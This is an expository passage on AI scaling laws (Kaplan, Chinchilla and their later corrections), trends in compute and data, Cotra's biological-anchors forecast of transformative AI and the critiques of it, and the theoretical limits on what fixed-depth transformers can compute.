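A DeepMind team then repeated the measurements on a larger scale. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best division of compute in three ways. They began by training each size of model for four different lengths of time and noting which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. They also fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. The loss formed a valley, and its lowest point marked the best size for that budget. Finally, they fitted a formula to all the results:

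L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Their published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The term with N is the extra loss from having limited parameters, and the term with D is the extra loss from training on limited text.

All three methods implied that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate, so a developer who quadruples the compute should double both. The team tested this by training Chinchilla, which used the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. This was over seven percentage points higher than Gopher's score, and Chinchilla also did better on a wide range of other tasks.

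The table applies the formula to several models, estimating compute as 6ND. The figures for models outside DeepMind are illustrative, because the constants depend on the training text and on how the software divides it into tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3 × 10²³ | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5 × 10²³ | 1.99 |
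| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 1.94 |
| Chinchilla with twice the compute | 99 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.91 |
| Chinchilla with 100 times the compute | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 |

At Chinchilla's size, the parameter term is 0.08 and the data term is 0.16. Adding the floor of 1.69 gives a loss of about 1.94. Doubling the compute, by multiplying parameters and tokens by 1.41 each, reduces the terms to 0.07 and 0.15 and the loss to 1.91. Perplexity falls from 6.9 to 6.8, and its floor is 5.4. Multiplying the compute by a hundred halves the gap between the loss and its floor.

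By the same formula, a model with half of Chinchilla's parameters and half its training text would match Gopher's predicted loss of 1.99 with little more than a quarter of Gopher's compute. DeepMind got this gain by learning how to divide compute between model size and training text, using the same hardware and architecture.

### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, the size of the adjustments that training makes to the parameters. Kaplan's group gave every model the same schedule, which lowered the rate to zero over about 130 billion tokens. Partway through that schedule, the loss is higher than it would be if the schedule had ended there, so short runs look worse than they are. This makes it seem best to use a small compute budget to train a very small model for a long time, which exaggerates how fast the best model size grows with compute.

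Diogo Almeida, who worked on language models at OpenAI when the 2020 law appeared, returned to this explanation in a 2026 blog post called *Scaling Laws, Honestly*. He called the fault a bug, admitted that he had missed it too, and asked for a correction to the original paper. His argument, as reported in a sensational Chinese news article, 新智元's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, is that the adjustments became tiny near the end of each run and the loss levelled off, so the models appeared to have nothing left to learn. The OpenAI paper had reported that its results were largely independent of the schedule. Almeida accepts that this was true for a fixed number of tokens, but the law was meant for unlimited data.

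Later experiments point to other causes. According to *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), Porian and colleagues repeated the study in 2024 and found that Kaplan's group had omitted the output layer from its compute totals, raised the learning rate too slowly at the start of small runs, and not tuned the training settings for each model size. Pearce and Song added that the group did not count the parameters in the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each possible token. This omission distorts the parameter counts of small models most. One model in the study had two layers and about 0.4 million parameters by the group's count, but its embedding table held another 6.4 million.

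Correcting these errors reproduces Chinchilla's result almost exactly, so the learning-rate schedule can account for little of the difference from the 2020 result. Porian and colleagues also obtained Chinchilla's law with a constant learning rate, so matching the schedule to the length of the run is not essential. A mismatched schedule could still have affected the 2020 result, since using a constant rate does not test the effect of a mismatch, but Almeida's account is at best incomplete.

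Chinchilla's fit also had an error. Its third method estimated that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have 40 billion parameters, far fewer than the 70 billion in the model the team built. Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), recovered the data from the paper's graphs and refitted the formula. The published margins of error were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs, but the team had probably done fewer than 500. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them. The Chinchilla team acknowledged the mistake.

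The refit agrees with the other two methods and supports a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which strengthens the advice on how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. It also raises the estimated minimum loss from 1.69 to about 1.82, which reduces the estimate of how much loss could still be removed by more than a third. With the new constants, doubling Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss from about 1.97 to 1.96. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) deliberately distorted the model sizes in the data in four ways and found that the main conclusions held despite sizeable errors.

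Developers have since deliberately departed from the 20-to-1 ratio. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. The original formula predicts a loss of 1.95 for this model, almost the same as Chinchilla's, with about a fifth more training compute. Because it has a ninth of Chinchilla's parameters, it costs far less to run, which matters more once millions of people use it.

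### What the laws leave out

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them, such as the second half of a common phrase, require no intelligence to predict. A model can lower its loss by learning more facts or by reasoning better, and the average does not show which. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* cites measurements that a language model stores about two bits of knowledge per parameter. Some of the improvement from making models larger therefore comes from storing more facts, as critics of scaling maintain.

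Performance on particular tasks is harder to predict than loss. *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws* discusses a study of 46 tasks by Lourie, Hu and Cho, who found that performance followed a predictable trend on only 39% of them. On other tasks, larger models did worse, results rose and fell, or there was no pattern. The post questions the exact figure, because people may disagree about which graphs count as predictable. Even if the figure were much higher, loss would still not predict performance on many tasks.

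The fitted floor, E, cannot show whether transformers have a representational limit either. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the unpredictability of text itself, but they did not measure that separately. E is the loss that remains when the other two terms shrink to zero. If no transformer of any size could predict certain passages that a different architecture could, the failure would add the same amount to the loss at every size. The fit would count that amount as part of E, and the curve would be smooth with or without such a limit.

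A scaling law fitted to one method also cannot predict how the next one will perform. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a scaling law a local empirical model, because different experimental conditions produce different slopes. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed the literature and found that the choice of equation, training set-up and fitting procedure can all change a study's conclusions. For example, the laws of 2020 and 2022 disagreed even though both groups studied the same architecture. Researchers would have to train models with a new method to find out whether its loss falls faster with scale or levels off at a lower value.

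### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent" for abilities on tasks where small models did no better than chance and larger ones did well, with little in between. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring method creates many of these jumps. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a mark only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time will score 0.1%. At 80% per token the score is 11%, and at 95% it is 60%. The underlying skill can improve steadily while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply.

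Genewein and colleagues accept this explanation for at least some of the jumps. It works best for long answers that get no credit unless they are entirely correct. It does not rule out the change Branwen describes, in which a network replaces memorised cases with a general procedure, because a smooth average over many tasks can hide a sudden change in one.

If some abilities do appear suddenly as models grow, the failures of today's models give skeptics of scaling only weak evidence about larger ones. But advocates of scaling then have no curve they can use to predict that a particular ability, such as an accurate self-model, will appear at a particular size.

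### How fast compute and data have grown

The argument against scaling starts from inputs that double about every year. Genewein and colleagues get their higher figure for growth in training compute, about fourfold a year, by multiplying two trends. The computation a dollar buys has risen about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and spending on hardware has risen about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade. At the combined rate, training compute doubles about every six months.

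Individual models fit this trend reasonably well. From GPT-3 in 2020 to Grok 4 in 2025, training compute rose from 3 × 10²³ to an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than fourfold a year. The growth rate depends on the starting point. OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero, released in 2017, used half as much compute as GPT-3, and counting from AlphaGo Zero gives a little under threefold a year.

Cluster size has grown more slowly. Microsoft announced a machine with 10,000 graphics chips for OpenAI in 2020, and xAI said in 2025 that it had used a cluster of 200,000 for Grok 4. That is growth of about 1.8-fold a year, so the number of chips is the only input that roughly doubled each year. Each chip also became faster. Datasets grew from 300 billion tokens for GPT-3 to 15 trillion for Llama 3 in four years, about 2.7-fold a year.

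Most of the growth in compute comes from increased spending, which is the part least likely to last. At 2.5-fold a year, a budget of $1 billion becomes almost $100 billion in five years. If budgets stopped growing, only the 1.5-fold annual improvement in hardware would remain, and a hundredfold increase in compute would take more than eleven years instead of a little over three. Genewein and colleagues also warn that moving data between thousands of chips can become slower than the calculation itself, which would reduce the benefit of larger clusters.

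### The remaining stock of human text

Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer whose compute quadruples each year needs twice as much text each year. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, though the true figure could be from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032. The central estimate is 20 times the amount of text Meta used for Llama 3, and if that amount doubled every year from 2024, it would reach the estimate in 2028.

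With Hoffmann's original constants, training on 300 trillion tokens would reduce the data term to 0.04, from 0.16 for Chinchilla. If the formula holds at that scale, the existing stock of text would remove most of the loss from limited data. Gaps in what the text covers, such as skills that people seldom write down, would then matter more than its quantity.

In September 2026, Forethought judged that the limited quantity and quality of data were already somewhat reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs. It thought that the shortage of good internet text had slowed progress in 2025, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning had kept up the overall pace.

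Developers can also use compute to make data. A model trained repeatedly on its own unfiltered output levels off or gets worse. But a model can produce better answers than usual by searching or working for longer, and its successor can learn from the best of them. AlphaGo Zero improved this way, helped by the rules of Go, which determine who has won. Simulations can supply experience in other fields where a program can check the result. Genewein and colleagues think the shortage of data may only slow progress if developers can scale up such data along with compute. They find it hard to say whether that will happen or whether the shortage will prove a fundamental limit.

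They also ask whether a model trained mainly on what people have written can form new concepts. They imagine a modern model trained on as many tokens as today, all limited to what people knew before Newton, and think it very unlikely that the model would reason its way to general relativity. The test is harsh, because no single person could have done that either. It took generations of people who could run experiments and learn from the results. But the model's training data would still have a gap in coverage that more text from the same period would not fill.

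Forethought expects that a lack of data won't stop progress, mainly because it thinks AI systems doing AI research will find a learning algorithm that needs far fewer examples. A network trained on chess is poor at Go, but the procedure that trained it can learn either game, so a better procedure found inside a data centre should also work on tasks outside it. Forethought thinks present methods may get AI to the point of doing this research, though it allows that a lack of data could hold up that step too, and its forecast for progress after that depends on finding the better algorithm.

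## The 2020 forecast built on brain compute, and how it fared

The best-known attempt to turn the brain's computing rate into a date came from Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) and when somebody could afford that much. Transformative here means powerful enough to raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's heads, summarized the forecast for general readers in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*. He defined TAI more concretely as systems that can automate essentially all the human work that advances science and technology. Later writers mostly treat the forecast as one about AGI.

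According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, the method treats compute as a key bottleneck. It therefore uses the date when enough compute becomes affordable as its estimate of when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive. Better algorithms affect the estimate only by reducing the compute required.

### Six guesses at the compute required

Cotra asked how much compute the training would take with the methods of 2020. She made six guesses, each tied to a quantity from biology, and used the same formula for four of them:

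training compute = F × H × D

F is the amount of computation the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. A person reading gets through three or four words in a second. Cotra used 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, close to Carlsmith's central figure, and assumed that a model would need ten times as much because the architectures of 2020 seemed less efficient.

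D is the number of training examples, which grows with the number of parameters raised to a power of about 0.8. Judging by existing networks, a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, roughly 1,700 times as many as GPT-3.

H is the effective horizon, the amount of experience the model needs to get one useful signal about how well it is doing. It is close to a single token for learning to write grammatical English, but could be a year or more for learning to pick up new skills over months, as people do. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from a second to several years plausible.

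Cotra illustrated the problem with a hypothetical mix of skills. A fixed share of the training data goes to skills that play out within a second, the same share of the remainder goes to skills that take ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. She therefore used three anchors for the brain-sized network, with short, medium and long horizons.

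For the medium horizon, the typical example lasts 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds, so at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s it takes 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Cotra's median for the whole training run was 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, or about 10¹⁴ examples. Training GPT-3 took a hundred-billionth of that compute.

The table shows her median for each anchor and the probability she gave it.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median compute (FLOP) | Weight |
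|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | A brain's compute over 32 years, multiplied by about 1,000 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Brain-sized model, typical example of 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, examples of about 5 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Brain-sized model, typical example of 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Brain-sized model, typical example of 1 year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
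| Evolution | Compute of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | not estimated | 10% |

Some later summaries give different figures. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, swaps the weights of the short and long horizons.

The lifetime anchor starts from 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, partly because existing models already needed far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text. The result, 10²⁷ FLOP, was still so low that a company might already have trained a transformative model. The largest training run of 2019, for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, used about 10²³ FLOP and cost around a million dollars. Cotra ruled out anything below that level and lowered the probability of anything up to 10²⁷, reasoning that companies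 would have spent much more if it paid. This raised the median to 10²⁸, and she still gave the anchor a weight of only 5%.

The genome anchor assumes that evolution searched among compact genomes, each specifying a large brain. A human genome holds about 750 million bytes, so Cotra gave the model about 750 million parameters. She doubted that researchers could design such a model. By the same reasoning, a model that learned new video games as quickly as people do would have cost only about $2 million to train in 2020, but nobody had trained one.

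To estimate evolution's compute, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by 10²¹ animals alive at any time and by 10⁴ FLOP/s for each animal. The typical ancestor in this calculation is about as simple as a nematode worm, because tiny animals are so numerous that their neurons together compute about as much as those of large ones. Cotra thought engineers could do much better than evolution. AlphaStar's training used less compute than one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar far surpassed the earliest animals with neurons.

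She gave an 80% chance that the amount of compute in the long-horizon requirement, or less, would be enough. She gave the other 20% to the possibility that 2020 algorithms would need as much compute as evolution used, or would fail with any amount she considered.

### From compute to a date

To get a date, Cotra also had to estimate how much compute a developer could buy in each future year. She assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this sum would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. She also assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years.

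Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the required compute every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, up to a fixed limit. She started from a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet's 2012 performance on image recognition with 44 times less training compute, a halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test, whereas transformative AI might need progress on several separate problems. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on the other main ones.

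Under the medium-horizon anchor, for example, the requirement starts at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2020 and halves every two years until it reaches its minimum, a thousandth of that, in 2040. In 2025, a billion dollars buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By 2040, the budget is about $180 billion and a dollar buys 64 times as much compute as in 2025, so the budget buys 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, a sixth of the requirement. The budget reaches its ceiling of roughly $400 billion two years later. After that, affordable compute grows mostly because prices fall, and it passes 3 × 10³¹ FLOP in about 2044.

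That calculation uses single numbers, whereas Cotra spread each anchor over many orders of magnitude. She also assumed there would be no TAI this century if all the anchors were too low. Both choices made her combined median later. Her forecast gave a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten.

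### The objections and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, rejected the whole method. He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that the amount one consumes is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. For example, the brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would expect AGI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with that much power.

Yudkowsky also pointed to Moravec, who in 1988 had used a similar method to predict human-level AI by 2010. Alexander recounts that computers reached Moravec's compute target in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Cotra could answer that Moravec had counted only the compute needed to run a mind and left out the far larger amount needed to train one. Including training improves on his method, but it became part of the calculation only after the field had changed how it built AI, and Yudkowsky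 expected further changes. A new method could make the old calculation irrelevant, much as a trend in engine power would not have captured why aeroplanes became possible within a few years.

Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms but thought they missed the method's purpose. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (Cold Takes), he uses the method to set limits on when AI will arrive. If scaling up known methods would eventually work, AI should arrive roughly by the year when enough compute becomes affordable, and a new method could only bring it sooner.

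This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, since his own argument implied earlier dates. The answer holds only if brute force would succeed at some affordable scale, which people who think algorithms set the limit deny. Even the evolution anchor may be too low to serve as an upper bound. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a forum post, points out that Cotra counted the compute needed to run the animals' nervous systems but not to simulate their environment. Running a simple video game for a model to learn from takes little compute, but simulating an environment rich enough to evolve intelligence might take a lot.

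The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the elaborate calculation depended on one or two inputs. He argued that if computing keeps getting cheaper indefinitely, developers can eventually afford almost any amount of it, so the forecast mostly restated its assumption that the price would keep falling. He added that the estimate for algorithmic progress came from one paper on image classifiers.

The forecast's median date varied by decades when other people chose the inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, changed the compute requirements to figures he found more reasonable and got a median around 2030. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament were much more pessimistic than Cotra about spending and prices, and their inputs moved the median to about 2090.

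Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the forecast's stated uncertainty was too small. Cotra gave the compute requirement a wide distribution but used fixed numbers for how fast computing got cheaper and algorithms improved. An error in a growth rate compounds every year, so even a small error can matter more than a tenfold error in the compute requirement.

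### What happened to the inputs

In 2023, Tom Davidson published a takeoff model, a forecast of how quickly AI would advance once it began to speed up its own development. He kept Cotra's compute framework and added a feedback loop in which AI systems do part of the research that improves AI. Adding the loop moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

Two years later, John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the following years. Alexander used the comparison to assess both forecasts in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times a year according to Epoch's figures. Over five years, the difference compounds to a factor of more than 200.

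The forecasts of physical compute were fairly accurate. Cotra's assumed budget and prices imply a largest training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, and outside estimates put Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶. Alexander notes that Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and prices but ignored the trend towards longer training runs.

Algorithmic efficiency accounts for about three quarters of the forecasts' error on a logarithmic scale. It grew about threefold a year on Epoch's figures, but the forecasts had assumed a factor of 1.3. Cotra had found a factor of about 1.7, which was already too low, and her decision to reduce it made the error larger. Alexander attributes the low original figure to the choice of task, which was matching AlexNet. That task was easy by then, with few improvements left to find, and later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks.

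When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, the date moved to 2030. A rough check with Cotra's central anchor, the medium-horizon one, gives nearly the same date. That anchor requires 10¹¹ times GPT-3's compute. If effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, it reaches that level in a little under eleven years, by 2031. At a factor of 3.6 a year, it would take about twenty years.

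Alexander concludes that the framework was sound but one bad input made its predicted date wrong. He adds that keeping only the anchor based on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, so the odder anchors had little effect on it.

A user of the forum LessWrong rejected this defence. The user argued that rough estimates work when each input is off by about a factor of two, because the errors partly cancel, and five such errors would typically leave the answer within a factor of five. But the method fails if an input has no known connection to the thing being estimated, and averaging several such inputs only hides the problem. The user's main example was the evolution anchor, because most of its compute comes from worms whose nervous systems have no obvious bearing on how human intelligence arose. In the user's view, Cotra's inclusion of that figure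 gave readers reason to doubt the others.

The reply also disputed Alexander's claim that no new method had upset the trend, arguing that reasoning models were the kind of change Yudkowsky had warned about because they improved results without the usual increase in training compute. Alexander sees them as a visible but small departure. One commenter on the forum partly defended Cotra, arguing that running a model for longer soon becomes expensive, so the older trend in training compute still matters more.

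The LessWrong reply is right about the anchors. The years since 2020 have tested Cotra's growth rates but not her guess at how much compute a transformative model needs, because no AI has yet met her definition of one. The corrected date of 2030 still depends on that guess. Replacing an input after seeing the data also makes any model look more accurate than its original forecast was.

Only the lifetime anchor has had something like a test. If algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, training Grok 4 in 2025 was equivalent to using about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, ten times the anchor's median. Yet the world economy has not started growing at 30% a year, which counts against the anchor, although its wide range included requirements well above the median.

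If efficiency rose only 1.3 times a year, Grok 4's equivalent is 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the anchor has not been reached. The efficiency figure therefore matters for judging the anchors as well as the date, and researchers disagree about what it means. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, compares three estimates. Epoch AI finds that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every 8 months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed a fourfold improvement a year, or a halving every 6 months. Gundlach and colleagues estimate about threefold a year.

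The three figures do not measure the same quantity, so they are not independent confirmation. Gundlach's group started from the prices of openly available models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware, so its figure measures the cost of using a model, while Cotra's calculation requires the cost of training one. Progress on today's tests might also not carry over to a transformative model, as she had warned. If the relevant rate of algorithmic progress is 1.5 times a year and physical compute grows 3.6 times a year, effective compute grows 5.4 times a year, and the medium-horizon requirement comes within reach in 2035 instead of 2031.

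The forecast's main error was therefore about algorithms, but this does not show that algorithms set the limit. Researchers found more improvements than Cotra expected, and most fit her picture of algorithms as a multiplier on compute. People who think a different kind of algorithm is necessary would say that the multiplier measures progress within a method that cannot reach the goal.

### What forecasters use instead

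Many forecasters now extrapolate from what models can do instead of from the brain. The research group METR measures the length of task that a model completes about half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. This length is the model's time horizon. Alexander reports that time horizons have grown to hours and are close to a full day. The AI Futures team, which includes Kokotajlo, guessed that AI would begin seriously improving itself once its horizon reached between a few weeks and a few months.

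Going from 16 hours to a working month of about 160 hours takes a little over three doublings, and going to three months takes about five. That would take one to two years at one doubling every four months, or two to three years at one every seven months. The forecast replaces an estimate of the brain's compute with a threshold for task length, which is also a guess. Alexander warns that METR's horizons may not apply directly to real work.

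He also uses METR's results to rule out Cotra's short-horizon anchor, since models can already do most tasks that take people seconds. This confuses Cotra's horizon, the length of experience behind each training signal, with METR's, the length of task a trained model can finish. If a model that learns mainly by predicting the next token can then do hours of work, its skills have transferred from a short training horizon to longer tasks, as the short-horizon anchor requires.

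Another alternative, Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, keeps Cotra's growth rates but bases the compute requirement on scaling laws instead of the brain. It combines spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress into effective compute, then compares this with the requirement. As a model's loss approaches its floor, a judge needs to read more text to tell the model's writing from a person's. Epoch estimates the compute at which telling them apart becomes hard even over long passages. The calculation assumes that a model which writes indistinguishably from a person can also do the person's work.

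In his 2026 article, Alexander puts most current forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 by 2022, and he suspects it is earlier now. He associates later dates with people who expect the present approach to fail. One of them wrote the forum post that put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 below one in a thousand.

Someone who accepts that scaling works can still forecast slower progress if they doubt that the money will last. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the compute of the largest training systems is growing 3.55-fold a year. At that rate, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, and the post argues that anyone is unlikely to spend $770 billion unless AI has become far more capable by then. If spending then stopped growing, compute would grow only as hardware improved, at 1.4-fold a year, and would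 take until 2050 to repeat its 2,000-fold increase between 2022 and 2028.

How much such a slowdown would delay AI depends heavily on algorithms. The post projects that systems in 2028 will train models with about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year and hardware improves 1.4-fold a year, effective compute reaches Cotra's medium-horizon requirement in 2031. If efficiency instead rises 1.3-fold a year, as Cotra and Davidson assumed, it takes until about 2047. The 2031 date also assumes that researchers can keep tripling efficiency when they no longer get much more compute each year for testing ideas.

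## What transformers can and cannot represent

Critics who say that architecture limits a system's intelligence may mean that the architecture cannot express some computation with any setting of its parameters, or only that training never finds the right setting. More data cannot fix the first problem, but more data, different data or a different training procedure may fix the second.

### The perceptron

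The perceptron, a network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s, was an early case of both limits. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, The New York Times expected the perceptron to lead to a computer that could walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert worked out what such machines can compute in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*.

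A single-layer perceptron cannot compute parity, which is whether the number of inputs that are on is odd. With two inputs, parity is the exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is on. A perceptron with weights a and b outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold t. When both inputs are off, the sum is 0 and the output should be 0, so t must be at least 0. When only one is on, the output should be 1, so a and b must each exceed t. But then a + b also exceeds t, so the perceptron outputs 1 when both inputs are on, when it should output 0. Since no weights and threshold can compute XOR, a single layer cannot learn it from any number of training examples.

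Adding a layer lets the network compute XOR. One unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are, and the output unit subtracts the second result from the first. Minsky and Papert knew that layered networks could do this, but nobody had a good way to train them, and they doubted that the extension would lead anywhere. Backpropagation, which became popular in 1986, provided a way to train these networks by working out how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error. The critics were right that scaling up the single-layer perceptron would never have been enough, but the solution was still a network that learned its weights from examples.

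### What one pass can compute

The corresponding limit for a transformer comes from its number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute only functions in the class TC⁰ in one pass.

TC⁰ is a class of problems defined by circuits of simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. These gates can take any number of inputs, while a NOT gate reverses a single input. A problem is in TC⁰ if such circuits can solve it for every input length under two conditions. The number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length, such as its square or cube. The depth, which is the longest chain of gates between input and output, must stay the same however long the input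 becomes. Roughly, these are the problems that many simple processors can solve together in a fixed number of rounds.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines how to prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can be translated into a circuit of fixed depth. Each operation inside a layer, such as multiplying two numbers, translates into a small circuit of fixed depth. Attention averages over all the tokens, which is the step that needs majority gates. Joining the circuits for a fixed number of layers gives a larger circuit whose depth is also fixed.

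Limited precision here means that the number of bits in each stored number grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Real models are more restricted, since they use 16 or 32 bits for inputs of any length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) extended the result to precision far beyond anything practical, so more precise arithmetic is not a realistic way to overcome the limit.

TC⁰ still includes many computations, such as adding long lists of numbers, multiplying and dividing. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that transformers can compute everything in TC⁰ if their width, the length of the list of numbers for each token, can grow with the input.

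### Tracking five shuffled balls

Keeping track of shuffled objects is probably outside TC⁰. If five balls start in the order A B C D E, swapping the first and third gives C B A D E. Swapping the second and fifth then gives C E A D B, and swapping the third and fourth gives C E D A B, with ball A in fourth place. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) point out in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that following chess moves, evaluating computer code and keeping track of things in a text can all contain this problem.

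Applying 1,000 swaps to five balls one at a time takes 1,000 steps. A parallel machine can be faster, because any two consecutive rearrangements can be combined into one, and five balls have only 120 possible orders. The machine combines the 1,000 swaps into 500 rearrangements, then into 250, and has the answer after ten rounds. A million swaps take twenty rounds. Each round uses some of a transformer's layers, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't handle a long enough list with this method.

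A cleverer method might need only a fixed number of rounds, and such methods exist for four or fewer balls. David Barrington proved in 1986 that the problem with five balls is as hard as any in the class NC¹. This class contains the problems that circuits can solve when each gate has at most two inputs and the depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. If TC⁰ circuits could track five balls, they could solve every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same. Most researchers in the field think the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that TC⁰ might even equal the apparently much larger class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by some power of the input length.

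If the classes differ, more training data cannot help, because data changes only the values of the parameters and the theorem covers every value. More width helps very little. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a model of fixed depth stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows as a power of the input length. A wide enough model could in principle memorise the answers, but five balls allow ten swaps, so there are 10²⁰ possible lists of just twenty swaps.

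The same paper tests the prediction. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million sequences of five-object rearrangements, each up to 1,024 items long, and recorded the longest sequence that each model tracked with at least 95% accuracy. Some of the models had 6 to 24 layers and the same width of 512. Others had 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024. With d for the number of layers, w for the width and n for the length tracked, the results fitted two formulas closely:

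- d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8
- n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7

Under the first formula, a model needs about five more layers each time the sequence of rearrangements doubles in length. A 6-layer model can track about 23 rearrangements, and a 24-layer model about 310. Under the second formula, doubling a model's width lets it track only about seven more rearrangements. If that formula held far outside the tested range, a 6-layer model would need a width of more than 10¹⁴ to track 310.

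The scaling laws do not show this difference. Kaplan's group found that a network's proportions hardly affected its loss, but depth matters enormously on this task. The loss is averaged over ordinary text, which contains few long chains of dependent steps, so a model can have a low loss without being able to follow them.

Ordinary scaling can still help under the theorem, because larger models usually have more layers and each extra layer multiplies the length of input a model can handle. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that d layers are enough for sequences of about 2^((d−9)/4) items. By that formula, 32 layers are enough for about 54 items, and 80 layers, the depth of a large Llama model, are enough for about 220,000. (The paper's introduction gives figures twice as high, which don't follow from its formula.) The limit is therefore certain to matter only for very long inputs, and a deep model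 might avoid it on most practical ones. But a model also has to learn a solution, and a language model has to use the same layers for everything else it does.

### Writing the steps down

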